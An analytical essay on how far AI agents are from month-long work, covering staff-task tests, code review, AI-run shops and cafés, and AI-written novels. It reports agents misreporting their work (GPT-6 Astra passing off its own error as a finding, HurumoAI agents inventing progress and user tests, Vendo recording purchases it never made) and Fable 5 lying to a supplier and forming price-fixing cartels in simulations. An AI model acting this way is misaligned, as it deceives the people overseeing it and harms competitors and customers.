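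AI agents' failures used to be obvious. A reader's comment on Epoch AI's newsletter cites early results in which 45.6% of failed projects were below professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. A client can quickly reject a video that stops halfway. As agents improve, more of their failed projects will presumably look finished, and clients will take longer to find the faults.

### Epoch AI's staff tasks

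Epoch AI tested how well models could do its employees' work. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision every time.

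One failure would be particularly dangerous in a long project. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In a month-long research project, an agent might spend the next three weeks investigating a result it had created by accident. Automatic tests might not catch the error, because the experiment ran and produced data.

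On a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch AI designer given the same job made a clean, simple one. The models were generally better at coding and data analysis than at learning a pattern from examples or exercising judgment.

Hong and colleagues left out one task, making a basic chart, because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them makes the remaining scores understate overall progress. Epoch AI's partial automation also suggests that employers may hand over small parts of a job well before an agent can do all of it.

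A later round tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees. That includes Fable 5.2, which matched or beat professionals on two-fifths of freelance projects.

The difference probably has two causes. A freelance project counts as a success if the AI's work is as good as one professional's, while Epoch AI's standard requires an agent to meet every requirement on a list. Epoch AI's tasks also depend more on knowing how a particular organisation works. Employees learned this over time, while the models had to learn it within a single attempt. This makes the test demanding but also relevant to month-long projects, because an agent that can't learn a workplace's habits gains much less from the extra time.

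### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

Software offers the clearest comparison between passing a test and producing acceptable work, because the same code can be checked both ways. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested AI agents on 18 jobs from two large open-source projects, one with about 100,000 lines of code and the other with eight million. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each job, averaging 1.3 hours. The agents did worse when researchers reviewed their work by hand than on the original programmers' tests.

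METR has since found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. If they rejected half at every task length, a model would have a 25% acceptance rate on tasks where it passes the tests half the time, and its acceptance rate would not exceed 50% on even the shortest tasks. The gap between passing tests and meeting a stricter standard also varies between models. On the benchmark that scored design and taste, Fable 5 met the stricter standard on 63% as many tasks as it passed on basic checks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Forecasts based on automatic tests alone could therefore give a misleading date for when AI systems will do acceptable month-long work.

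A rejected change is often easy to fix, though. Maintainers also send back code written by people, usually with comments, and the programmer revises it. An agent that can use those comments may need only a few minutes of a maintainer's time for each change, but a person still has to keep reviewing the work. If a month-long project consisted of 20 changes and maintainers would reject half of them at first, someone would have to catch about ten faulty changes along the way, or the agent would build later work on top of them.

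## Starting and running a company

On the most ambitious reading of the claim, an AI system would run a business with no human input. That requires skills that freelance clients and code maintainers don't ask for, such as finding customers.

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to create a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of human time a month. According to *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick 2026), the model screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales reps about park and water projects before they went out to bid. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also wrote a marketing plan and proposed prices.

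Mollick would have been impressed to get this work from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. So an agent can already do a planning job that might well take people a month.

But Prebid Brief never had a customer. Mollick halted the launch when the model asked to start sending records requests to local governments, because he feared that customers would pay for a poor product. The plan assumed infrastructure that didn't exist yet, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales. The model estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

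### What a founder has to do

The judgments in this table draw on Mollick's test, the software benchmarks and the trials of AI-run businesses.

| Part of the job | What agents can do in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Compare ideas and write a plausible plan, but they have misjudged what people will buy | Ability |
| Building it | Build much of a software product, but they need people for physical work | Ability for software, access for physical work |
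| Registering the firm and opening accounts | Prepare applications, but they can't own the firm or answer for it | Law |
| Finding customers | Write advertisements and contact prospects, with little evidence so far of steady sales | Ability |
| Handling money | Set prices and pay suppliers through accounts that people provide | Access at first, then ability |
| Correcting course | Deal with single problems, but they repeat mistakes and stick to losing plans | Ability |

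Lack of access is the easiest obstacle to remove, because an owner can give an agent a bank card, a phone number and an email address. In September 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began offering a platform called Pion. It connects agents to email, phone, banking and a web browser, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs says Pion can run any company "fully autonomously", but it is a research preview with a waitlist.

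### A simulated year of selling snacks

Andon Labs began with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine by finding suppliers, ordering stock and keeping the machine full. These tasks are simple, so the simulation mainly tests whether an agent can keep doing them over a long period.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run, but its shortest run failed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, announced by email that the business was closing, and later sent an "emergency" message about fees charged after the closure.

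The Decoder reports that every model in the study had some runs that went wrong, and the models rarely recovered. A larger context window didn't prevent the breakdowns. An agent can have the right delivery date in its context, misread it, and then base many later decisions on the error.

Andon Labs' successor test, *Vending-Bench 2*, adds more of the problems real businesses face. The agent starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. It pays $2 a day for the machine's location, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

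Each run of Vending-Bench 2 involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A conference slide described in AI Engineer (2026) lists the benchmark at about 2,000 turns and the others at 175 or fewer.

By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the collapses of 2025 no longer limit them. They also find good prices by negotiating persistently or switching suppliers.

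AI systems still fall well short of a skilled person. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, starting from GPT-6 Astra's result, it would reach $63,000 in mid-2031. That date is very rough, because a single new model can beat the trend by a lot. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 equals five months of average progress.

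Agents show a different weakness when they manage several machines at once. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents run a network of vending machines and have to pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a program with fixed rules for controlling stock. Since current models write software well, an agent could presumably have written a similar program and followed it. If so, the agents struggled to choose a method, which founders have to do all the time.

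### A shop in Anthropic's office

Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025, tested the same job with real goods and customers. Its first phase lasted about a month, so it directly tested month-long work. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent could research products on the web and use email to contact wholesalers and request physical help. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop.

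Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, and it had what The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* calls an identity crisis. It kept operating throughout, but an owner would not have wanted it to continue that way.

The second phase made a profit. Anthropic thought Claudius had probably lacked the right tools, so it added software to track customers, improved the agent's web search and browsing, and introduced another agent as chief executive. It also used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and opened sites in New York and London. Because Anthropic made so many changes at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. The Decoder reports that the agents still made legal errors and gave in to manipulation, often because they were too friendly.

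Claudius hardly had to look for customers. Anthropic's employees worked near the shop and could ask for what they wanted, so Claudius didn't have to attract strangers or compete with nearby shops. Andon Labs' other early sites had the same advantage. By August 2025, the company had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, and Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asked.

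At the *Wall Street Journal*, one AI agent ran a kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 while another acted as its chief executive. The system ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters also talked it into giving away its entire stock, and the business ended in what Futurism describes as financial ruin.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' agents had become harder to fool. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tested one called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a conference. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter from the hotel, but dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event, though the goods arrived just in time.

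Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that humans probably couldn't do much better than the agent running Anthropic's vending machine. Andon Labs estimates that a skilled person could make four times as much in the simulation. These claims could both be right, since an office full of interested colleagues is a much easier market than the simulation, which has dishonest suppliers. Petersson also said that agents do better at simpler businesses.

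### The café and the gift shop

In 2026 Andon Labs tried two businesses that had to attract customers from the street. The Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April under Mona, an agent powered by Google's Gemini. Human baristas make and serve the coffee, and Mona handles almost everything else.

Mona was told only to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. It started well, setting up electricity and internet, advertising jobs on LinkedIn, obtaining permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with bakery wholesalers, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. A person might need weeks to do all this, especially in an unfamiliar city.

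Mona did worse at day-to-day operations. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited context window, saying that Mona "completely forgets" having placed an order once it drops out of the window.

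This fault differs from the misread deliveries in Vending-Bench and should be easier to fix. Requiring the agent to check a stock list before every order would prevent most duplicate purchases, though it wouldn't stop the agent from ordering tomatoes when nothing on the menu uses them.

By May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of over $21,000, according to AJC's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so these figures alone don't mean that the café was failing. The figures were worse in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the café's takings, before counting wages, rent or coffee beans.

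Sales have probably fallen since the spring. Early sales averaged at least $200 a day, and ten purchases a day would have to average $20 each to match that. Many of the first customers may have come to see a café run by an AI and had no reason to return.

The gift shop, Andon Market, is in San Francisco. Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, had a budget of $100,000, a company card, a phone number and a view of the shop through security cameras. Tom Ryan reported for RetailWire that Luna chose the concept, the stock, the prices and the staff. Its first selection included tote bags, games and books about AI, and it also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An early account, *When an AI agent opens a new store*, reports total revenue of only $2,000. In it, co-founder Axel Backlund suggests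 that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but perhaps lacked "a strategic element".

Five months after the opening, a reporter for SFGate found the shop empty on a sunny weekday and still stocked with a jumble of novelty gifts. The budget was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. At the average rate of loss so far, the remaining money would last until about April 2027. A human owner might have changed the stock or the whole concept within those five months, but the reports contain little evidence that Luna did.

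Its employees also do more than carry out instructions. Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost like running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because going there would leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked Carson to remove it. Carson still calls Luna a decent manager that is flexible when staff need time off.

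### One person with many agents

Press accounts often use "AI-run" for two different arrangements. In one, a person decides what the company is for and steps in when the agents go wrong. In the other, nobody does either after the launch, even if things go badly. The distinction doesn't depend on the number of agents. A firm with one owner and a hundred agents still has human input if the owner corrects them every morning.

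In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff set up HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and staff were AI agents. The agents could use email, Slack and the phone. Ratliff recounted in *Wired* and the podcast *Shell Game* that they reported progress and user tests that had never happened. When he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up their prepaid credit. With help from a computer science student, he limited how many times each agent could speak in a meeting.

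After about three months the company had a working web application, Sloth Surf, in which an agent browses the internet for someone who wants to procrastinate. This shows that one person and a group of agents can launch a product, but not that anyone will pay for it. The agents also needed constant human correction for problems that a manager would rarely have with human staff.

Andon Labs' businesses are closer to the second arrangement but don't fully fit it. Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* that the company's agents run businesses without human decision-makers. That seems broadly accurate for daily decisions about stock and prices. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that an Andon Labs employee who lives near the café looks after the register and technical matters but rarely comes by.

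People had more say at the gift shop, as Luna's first dismissal of an employee shows. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and needed a reminder. Luna then recommended dismissal, but humans reviewed and carried out the decision, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). An agent with no one to remind it might have kept tolerating the lateness.

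Mollick's test had a small human role by design, at 20 minutes a month. That is four hours a year, enough to sign documents and approve a few decisions. Mollick thought a real attempt at Prebid Brief would need a few hours of human work a week, perhaps 30 times as much, though still far less than a founder usually works.

### Who owns the business

Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market." Luna arguably operates the store but does not own it. Andon Labs' founders signed the three-year lease, and Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

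An AI system isn't a legal person, so it can't own property, employ anyone or be sued, and Utah and Idaho have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. In Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, every director of a corporation must be a human being. US banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening its first account. Nearly every US state has adopted an electronic-transactions law that lets software agree to contracts, but those contracts bind the person or firm that uses the software.

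The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that it follows an AI system's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. This would still require a person to create the company, and the arrangement might not last, because US statutes typically dissolve a company that stays without members for a set period.

"Without human input" can therefore only mean that people supply the money, signatures and legal responsibility but make no business decisions. Better models won't remove the need for people in these roles by 2030, though legislatures could remove it by changing the law. Filling these roles need not take much time, since an owner might sign a few forms and then leave the agent alone.

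Owners have good reason not to do that, because they answer for what the agent does. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 falsely told a supplier in one simulation that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' internal business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test with competing vending machines, in which models began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

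Price-fixing between real competitors is a crime in the United States, and blaming the agent is unlikely to satisfy a prosecutor. To avoid that risk, an owner has to read the agent's emails or pay someone to do so, and either adds human input. The legal obstacle is partly a problem of the agent's ability, because an owner could safely stop checking an agent that reliably obeyed the law.

### A fair success rate

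Human founders often fail too, so an AI that fails at a start-up has not necessarily done worse than a person would. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year, about half within five years and roughly two-thirds within ten. Closure is an imperfect measure of failure, because some owners close a successful business to retire and others keep an unprofitable one open for years.

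METR's usual standard of 50% success would be unfair if success meant building a profitable company, since skilled people might not reach it either. It would be far too easy if success meant staying open for a month, which nearly every new business does. The Stockholm café has stayed open for seven months, but its backer is willing to lose money on an experiment.

A better comparison would follow Richard Ngo's definition of a one-month AGI, which has to beat most experts given the same amount of time. Researchers would give agents and experienced founders equal budgets in similar markets, then count how many in each group had, say, paying customers after a month and a profit after a year. The agents' costs would include tokens and any hours people spent helping them. Nobody has published such a trial.

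Without a human baseline, a few failures are weak evidence about agents' success rate. Suppose that one in five experienced founders would make a profit within a year. If agents were exactly as good, two independent AI-run shops would both fail 64% of the time, and the chance that every shop failed would not drop below 5% until there were 14 of them. The café and the gift shop are better evidence about how agents fail. Some of their losses came from mistakes that a competent person would have avoided, such as ordering canned tomatoes for a café whose menu doesn't use them.

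Agents could also be worth using at a success rate too low to sustain a human founder. One person who spent 20 minutes a month on each venture could oversee 60 of them in 20 hours. If only 5% succeeded, the owner would have three successful ventures and might come out ahead if the agents were cheap enough to run. But customers of the other 57 might lose out, and Mollick stopped Prebid Brief before it sold anything for that reason.

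## Writing a novel

A language model can write 100,000 words of fiction for little more than a dollar, but no program can check whether they are any good. Software could check the compiler and the formal proofs, although these took agents a great deal of work to produce.

Human working time is also a poor guide to how hard a novel is to write. Kazuo Ishiguro drafted most of *The Remains of the Day* in four weeks, while Donna Tartt took about a decade to write *The Goldfinch*. To write 100,000 words in METR's work-month of 167 hours, a person would have to average about 600 words an hour, and few people could plan, write and revise a good book at that pace.

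### Why a large context window isn't enough

English prose averages about 1.3 tokens per word, so a 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens. Current models can take in that much at once. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic et al., 2026) describes a model trained on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, about twice the length of such a novel. A model like this can still have the full text of every earlier chapter in its context window when it writes the last one.

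But a model can have a fact in its context window and fail to use it. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (Elkins, 2026) cites a test called NoCha, in which models judge whether claims about whole novels are true. Models averaged 59.8% accuracy on claims that a single sentence could settle, and 41.6% on claims that depended on the book as a whole. The test dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but a novelist needs to reason about the whole book in every chapter.

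Elkins, a humanities scholar who has experimented with language models since GPT-2, argues that plot is a further difficulty. A good plot twist has to surprise readers but seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. A model that writes one word after another has to plant such clues before it reaches the twist. Anthropic's researchers found that a model chose its rhyme before writing a line of verse, so models can plan ahead, but in that case only by a line or two. Elkins's argument applies mainly to a book written in one pass, since an outline can contain the twist from the start.

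The number of possible contradictions also grows faster than the book. If a story establishes n facts and each has to agree with all the others, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep consistent, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 facts and 499,500 for 1,000. Most pairs never matter, such as a character's eye colour and the date of a shipwreck, but a writer who makes up the story chapter by chapter can't know in advance which ones will.

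### How agents write long fiction

Models still struggle to write even a 10,000-word story in a single response. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) asked two models for stories of that length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within 20% of the target on 21% of first attempts, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 74%. Systems for longer fiction therefore write one chapter or segment at a time.

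The prompts in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) use a simple version of this method. The model writes an outline, then writes each segment in turn, guided by the outline, earlier segments and a running summary. When the summary gets too long, the model shortens it.

Wan and Chen's own scaffold is more elaborate and works as follows:

1. The model expands the user's idea into a 300-word premise, a synopsis, a few acts and finally a chapter-by-chapter outline, which then stays fixed. A 100,000-word novel has 40 chapters.
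2. It writes each chapter from the outline and a structured record of the story so far. It doesn't see earlier chapters unless it chooses to search or reread them.
3. The scaffold counts the words and rejects any chapter that is more than 20% too long or too short.
4. The model updates the record. This covers the current state of each character, past events that may matter later, and promises the story still has to keep, such as explaining a planted clue.

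At the end of one novel, the record held 17 characters, 153 past events and six unkept promises. It was about a sixth as long as the novel. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 100,000-word draft took an average of 259 calls to the model and cost $1.32.

The record is there because running summaries lose details. In one story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote from a summary, a Dr Vale says she was born in 1961. As the model repeatedly paraphrased its own notes, this became "approximately 1963" in a later summary, and then 6 February 1963 near the end of the story.

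A structured record can make a different kind of mistake permanent. In another story, a bishop is named Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane from the fifth on. The model copied the new name into the record and used it in later chapters. The scaffold includes a tool for correcting earlier text, but the models used it only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average. Most human novelists reread the whole draft before submitting it and would have a chance to notice the changed name, but Wan and Chen's scaffold has no such stage.

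Some systems do revise, including *MUSE* (2026), which uses scripts to search Chinese fiction for about twenty kinds of prose habits typical of AI, such as clichés and overused dashes. It then rewrites the harmful cases and leaves those that serve a purpose. Revising this way is easier for wording than for plot, because a script can't measure how well an ending works.

Zierstek and colleagues at Pageshift Entertainment changed the model instead of the scaffold. They took about 6,000 public-domain books, used AI to derive a detailed plan from each, and trained a model to turn a short request into a plan, and the plan into the original text. The model's opening chapters left an important mystery unresolved 32.2% of the time, compared with less than 8% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The team suspects that training a model to be a helpful assistant teaches it to clear up uncertainty, which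 spoils suspense.

The specialised model was worse at following its plans. Its chapters scored 73% for this at the start of a book and 51% at the end, which the team considers too low for reliable book-length writing.

### Contradictions and repetition

Wan and Chen measured consistency by having another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, look for contradictions. It missed many when it had to list every error in a very long text, so they had it check roughly the last 10,000 words against the whole story and report only the contradictions that appeared there. The table shows how many it reported per 10,000 words.

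| Model and method | 10,000-word stories | 100,000-word novels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a running summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with a running summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with a structured record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

With a structured record, a novel ten times as long has only slightly more errors per page. This is encouraging for other long projects because it suggests that good notes can preserve much of the information a model would otherwise lose.

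The absolute numbers are much less trustworthy. At 7.2 per 10,000 words, a whole novel would have about 72 reported contradictions. But when Wan and Chen planted contradictions as a test, the checking model reported each one about four times, under different headings, so the true number could be nearer 20. It also reported a contradiction in 79% of the control passages, which had none, though most of these reports were about a shift in style that the inserted text had caused.

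The number of errors found in a story depends heavily on the checker. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, using OpenAI's o4-mini to find the errors. GPT-5 averaged 0.11 errors per 10,000 words. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna, writing a story in one response, averaged 8.0 in Wan and Chen's test, about 70 times as many. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference must come from how the two groups counted errors.

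Human readers may not notice many of these errors. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories and paid two professional web novelists to find them. The novelists caught 17%, while the automatic checker caught 55%. The novelists can't have read very closely, since they earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days, but people reading for pleasure may not read closely either.

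Repetition may be a bigger problem for readers who buy more than one AI novel. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that one model began 22% of its stories with the same four words, though the typical figure was 2.7% to 4.4%. Banning an overused name doesn't necessarily help, because another may replace it, as when the researchers banned Elara and Hemlock became more common.

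Plots are repetitive too. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) compared human stories with stories that five AI models wrote from matching premises, 61,608 in all, averaging about 5,000 words. The AI stories explained their themes more openly and kept to a single tidy plot, while the human ones had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. A program that used only such narrative choices, and not wording, separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2%, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Editing the AI stories' style didn't make them harder to identify, so revision passes that remove clichés leave much of what makes AI fiction recognisable.

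### Blind tests with short passages

The best-known evidence that AI can write well is a blind test in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

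The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, to produce a separate version for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short excerpts, and trained that author's version to write each excerpt from a description of its content.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The paper reports most results as odds ratios. Converted to percentages, they show how often readers chose the AI passage:

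| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Trained writers clearly preferred human passages to AI ones before fine-tuning, but afterwards they preferred the AI passages, by a modest margin on quality and a large one on style. General readers leaned towards AI on quality even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better.

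*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes a version of the experiment with 131 lay readers. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons with instructed models, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI text in 62%. In interviews, the expert writers said that learning they had preferred AI writing shook their confidence in their own taste. In a much larger but less controlled *New York Times* quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

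These results are weak evidence about whether AI can write a novel. A 450-word passage is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word book, and the instructions supplied its content, taken from a passage the real author had written, so the AI didn't have to invent a plot or remember anything from 200 pages earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the language models of the time couldn't sustain coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without help, but expected this to change. Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, against about $25,000 for one of the human writers, but the $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

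Researchers can test whole books with human readers, but doing so is expensive. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) paid readers $110 per book for about four hours' work, and they often preferred the human version. At that rate, having 30 people read each of 20 novels would cost $66,000. The result concerns prose rather than storytelling, because a translator starts from a finished plot.

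Elkins's laboratory is studying complete AI-generated novels in what it describes as one of the first such evaluations. So far it has released only a preliminary finding that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on the prompts, settings and workflow. If that holds up, a bad novel from a simple prompt is weak evidence about what the model could do with a better scaffold.

### AI in published novels

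Writers who disclose their use of AI range from those who barely used it to those who mostly gave it instructions. Rie Kudan, whose novel *Tokyo Sympathy Tower* won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, said that about 5% of the book quoted AI-generated sentences. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, an online list, includes several winners of the Hoshi Award, a Japanese short-story prize. Three of the award's four general-division winners in 2026 had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease, while another started from ChatGPT's text and rewrote it heavily. In France, the new Prix Pascal will go to a manuscript written with AI. Entrants must disclose their tools and methods, according to The Bookseller's *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France*.

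Coral Hart told the *Guardian* that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, according to *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. That is about one every two days, which leaves little time for rewriting. Hart advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, although Amazon's self-publishing service requires them to report it to the company.

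Many people seem to be doing something similar. Russell and colleagues cite a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon. The AI detector Pangram flagged nearly 20% of them as largely AI-generated, a share that had risen by 41% in a year. But Pangram can miss AI text. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, it recognised 97% of the passages from instructed models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

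In March 2026 the established publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a detection result suggested that about 78% of it was AI-generated. Russell and colleagues call it the first commercially published novel cancelled over AI allegations.

The most prominent dispute concerns *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"), a debut novel by the Haitian-born Quebec writer Thélyson Orélien. *Did AI write the French book of the year?* (Thomas, 2026), an article in *The Spectator*, reports that the novel sold nearly 35,000 copies in France in five weeks, found publishers in more than 20 countries and won four prizes. Then an anonymous account on X ran parts of it through Pangram and said that AI had written almost all of it.

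Orélien denies using AI. Some of his defenders argue that the detector mistakes his creolised French for machine writing. To test this, a blogger ran the same detector on 20 texts that Orélien wrote between 2010 and 2017. It rated 14 as human, six as mixed and none as AI. This counts against the idea that his style alone explains the result for the novel, but the six mixed ratings show that the detector misclassifies some of his writing.

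The Goncourt Academy removed the book from its longlist in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orélien promised a file of evidence that he had written it himself. He has since stopped compiling that file, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026), and also faces claims of plagiarism. The German publisher Rowohlt has cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of AI. These events don't establish how much of the book, if any, came from a model.

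Such accusations are hard to disprove. In November, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*. She says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she didn't, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

### Has AI written a novel yet?

If a novel is a finished story of 100,000 words with a beginning, a plot and an ending, AI could write one by 2026. Wan and Chen's system produces such books from a short prompt with no human help. This definition is the closest to how METR counts success, because a program can check the length and the number of chapters. But few people would accept it as the meaning of "writing a novel".

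A more demanding test is whether people choose to read to the end. Some almost certainly do. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studies people who generate stories to read themselves, and cites one who claims to be "extremely addicted to ai story generators". People who can request exactly the story they want may forgive flaws that would put off other readers, so this is weaker evidence about novels for sale. Sales figures don't settle this either, since people buy books they never finish. Amazon could answer the question for many self-published novels, because its Kindle Unlimited subscription service pays authors by the number of pages read.

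Richard Ngo predicted in 2023 that AI would write "publishable" books by the end of 2025, which implies a different test, whether an editor would buy the manuscript without knowing that AI wrote it. If the detector was even roughly right about *Shy Girl*, a major publisher has already accepted a novel made up largely of AI text. Editors can't count on recognising such text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people did no better than chance at recognising AI-written self-descriptions, though people who use language models for writing every day were much better at spotting AI non-fiction. But a publisher's purchase doesn't show how much a person planned, selected and rewrote. There is no known case of an editor unknowingly buying a novel that an AI agent wrote alone.

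When Elkins asks whether people could fall in love with AI fiction, her standard is literary merit. No novel known to be mainly the work of AI has met it. Orélien's book won prizes, but he denies that AI wrote most of it, and about 95% of Kudan's prize-winning book was her own words. Trained writers preferred passages from fine-tuned models to their colleagues' work 58% of the time. This is still the strongest evidence that AI might meet the standard, but the passages were only about a page and a half long.

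## What could speed up or slow down progress before 2030

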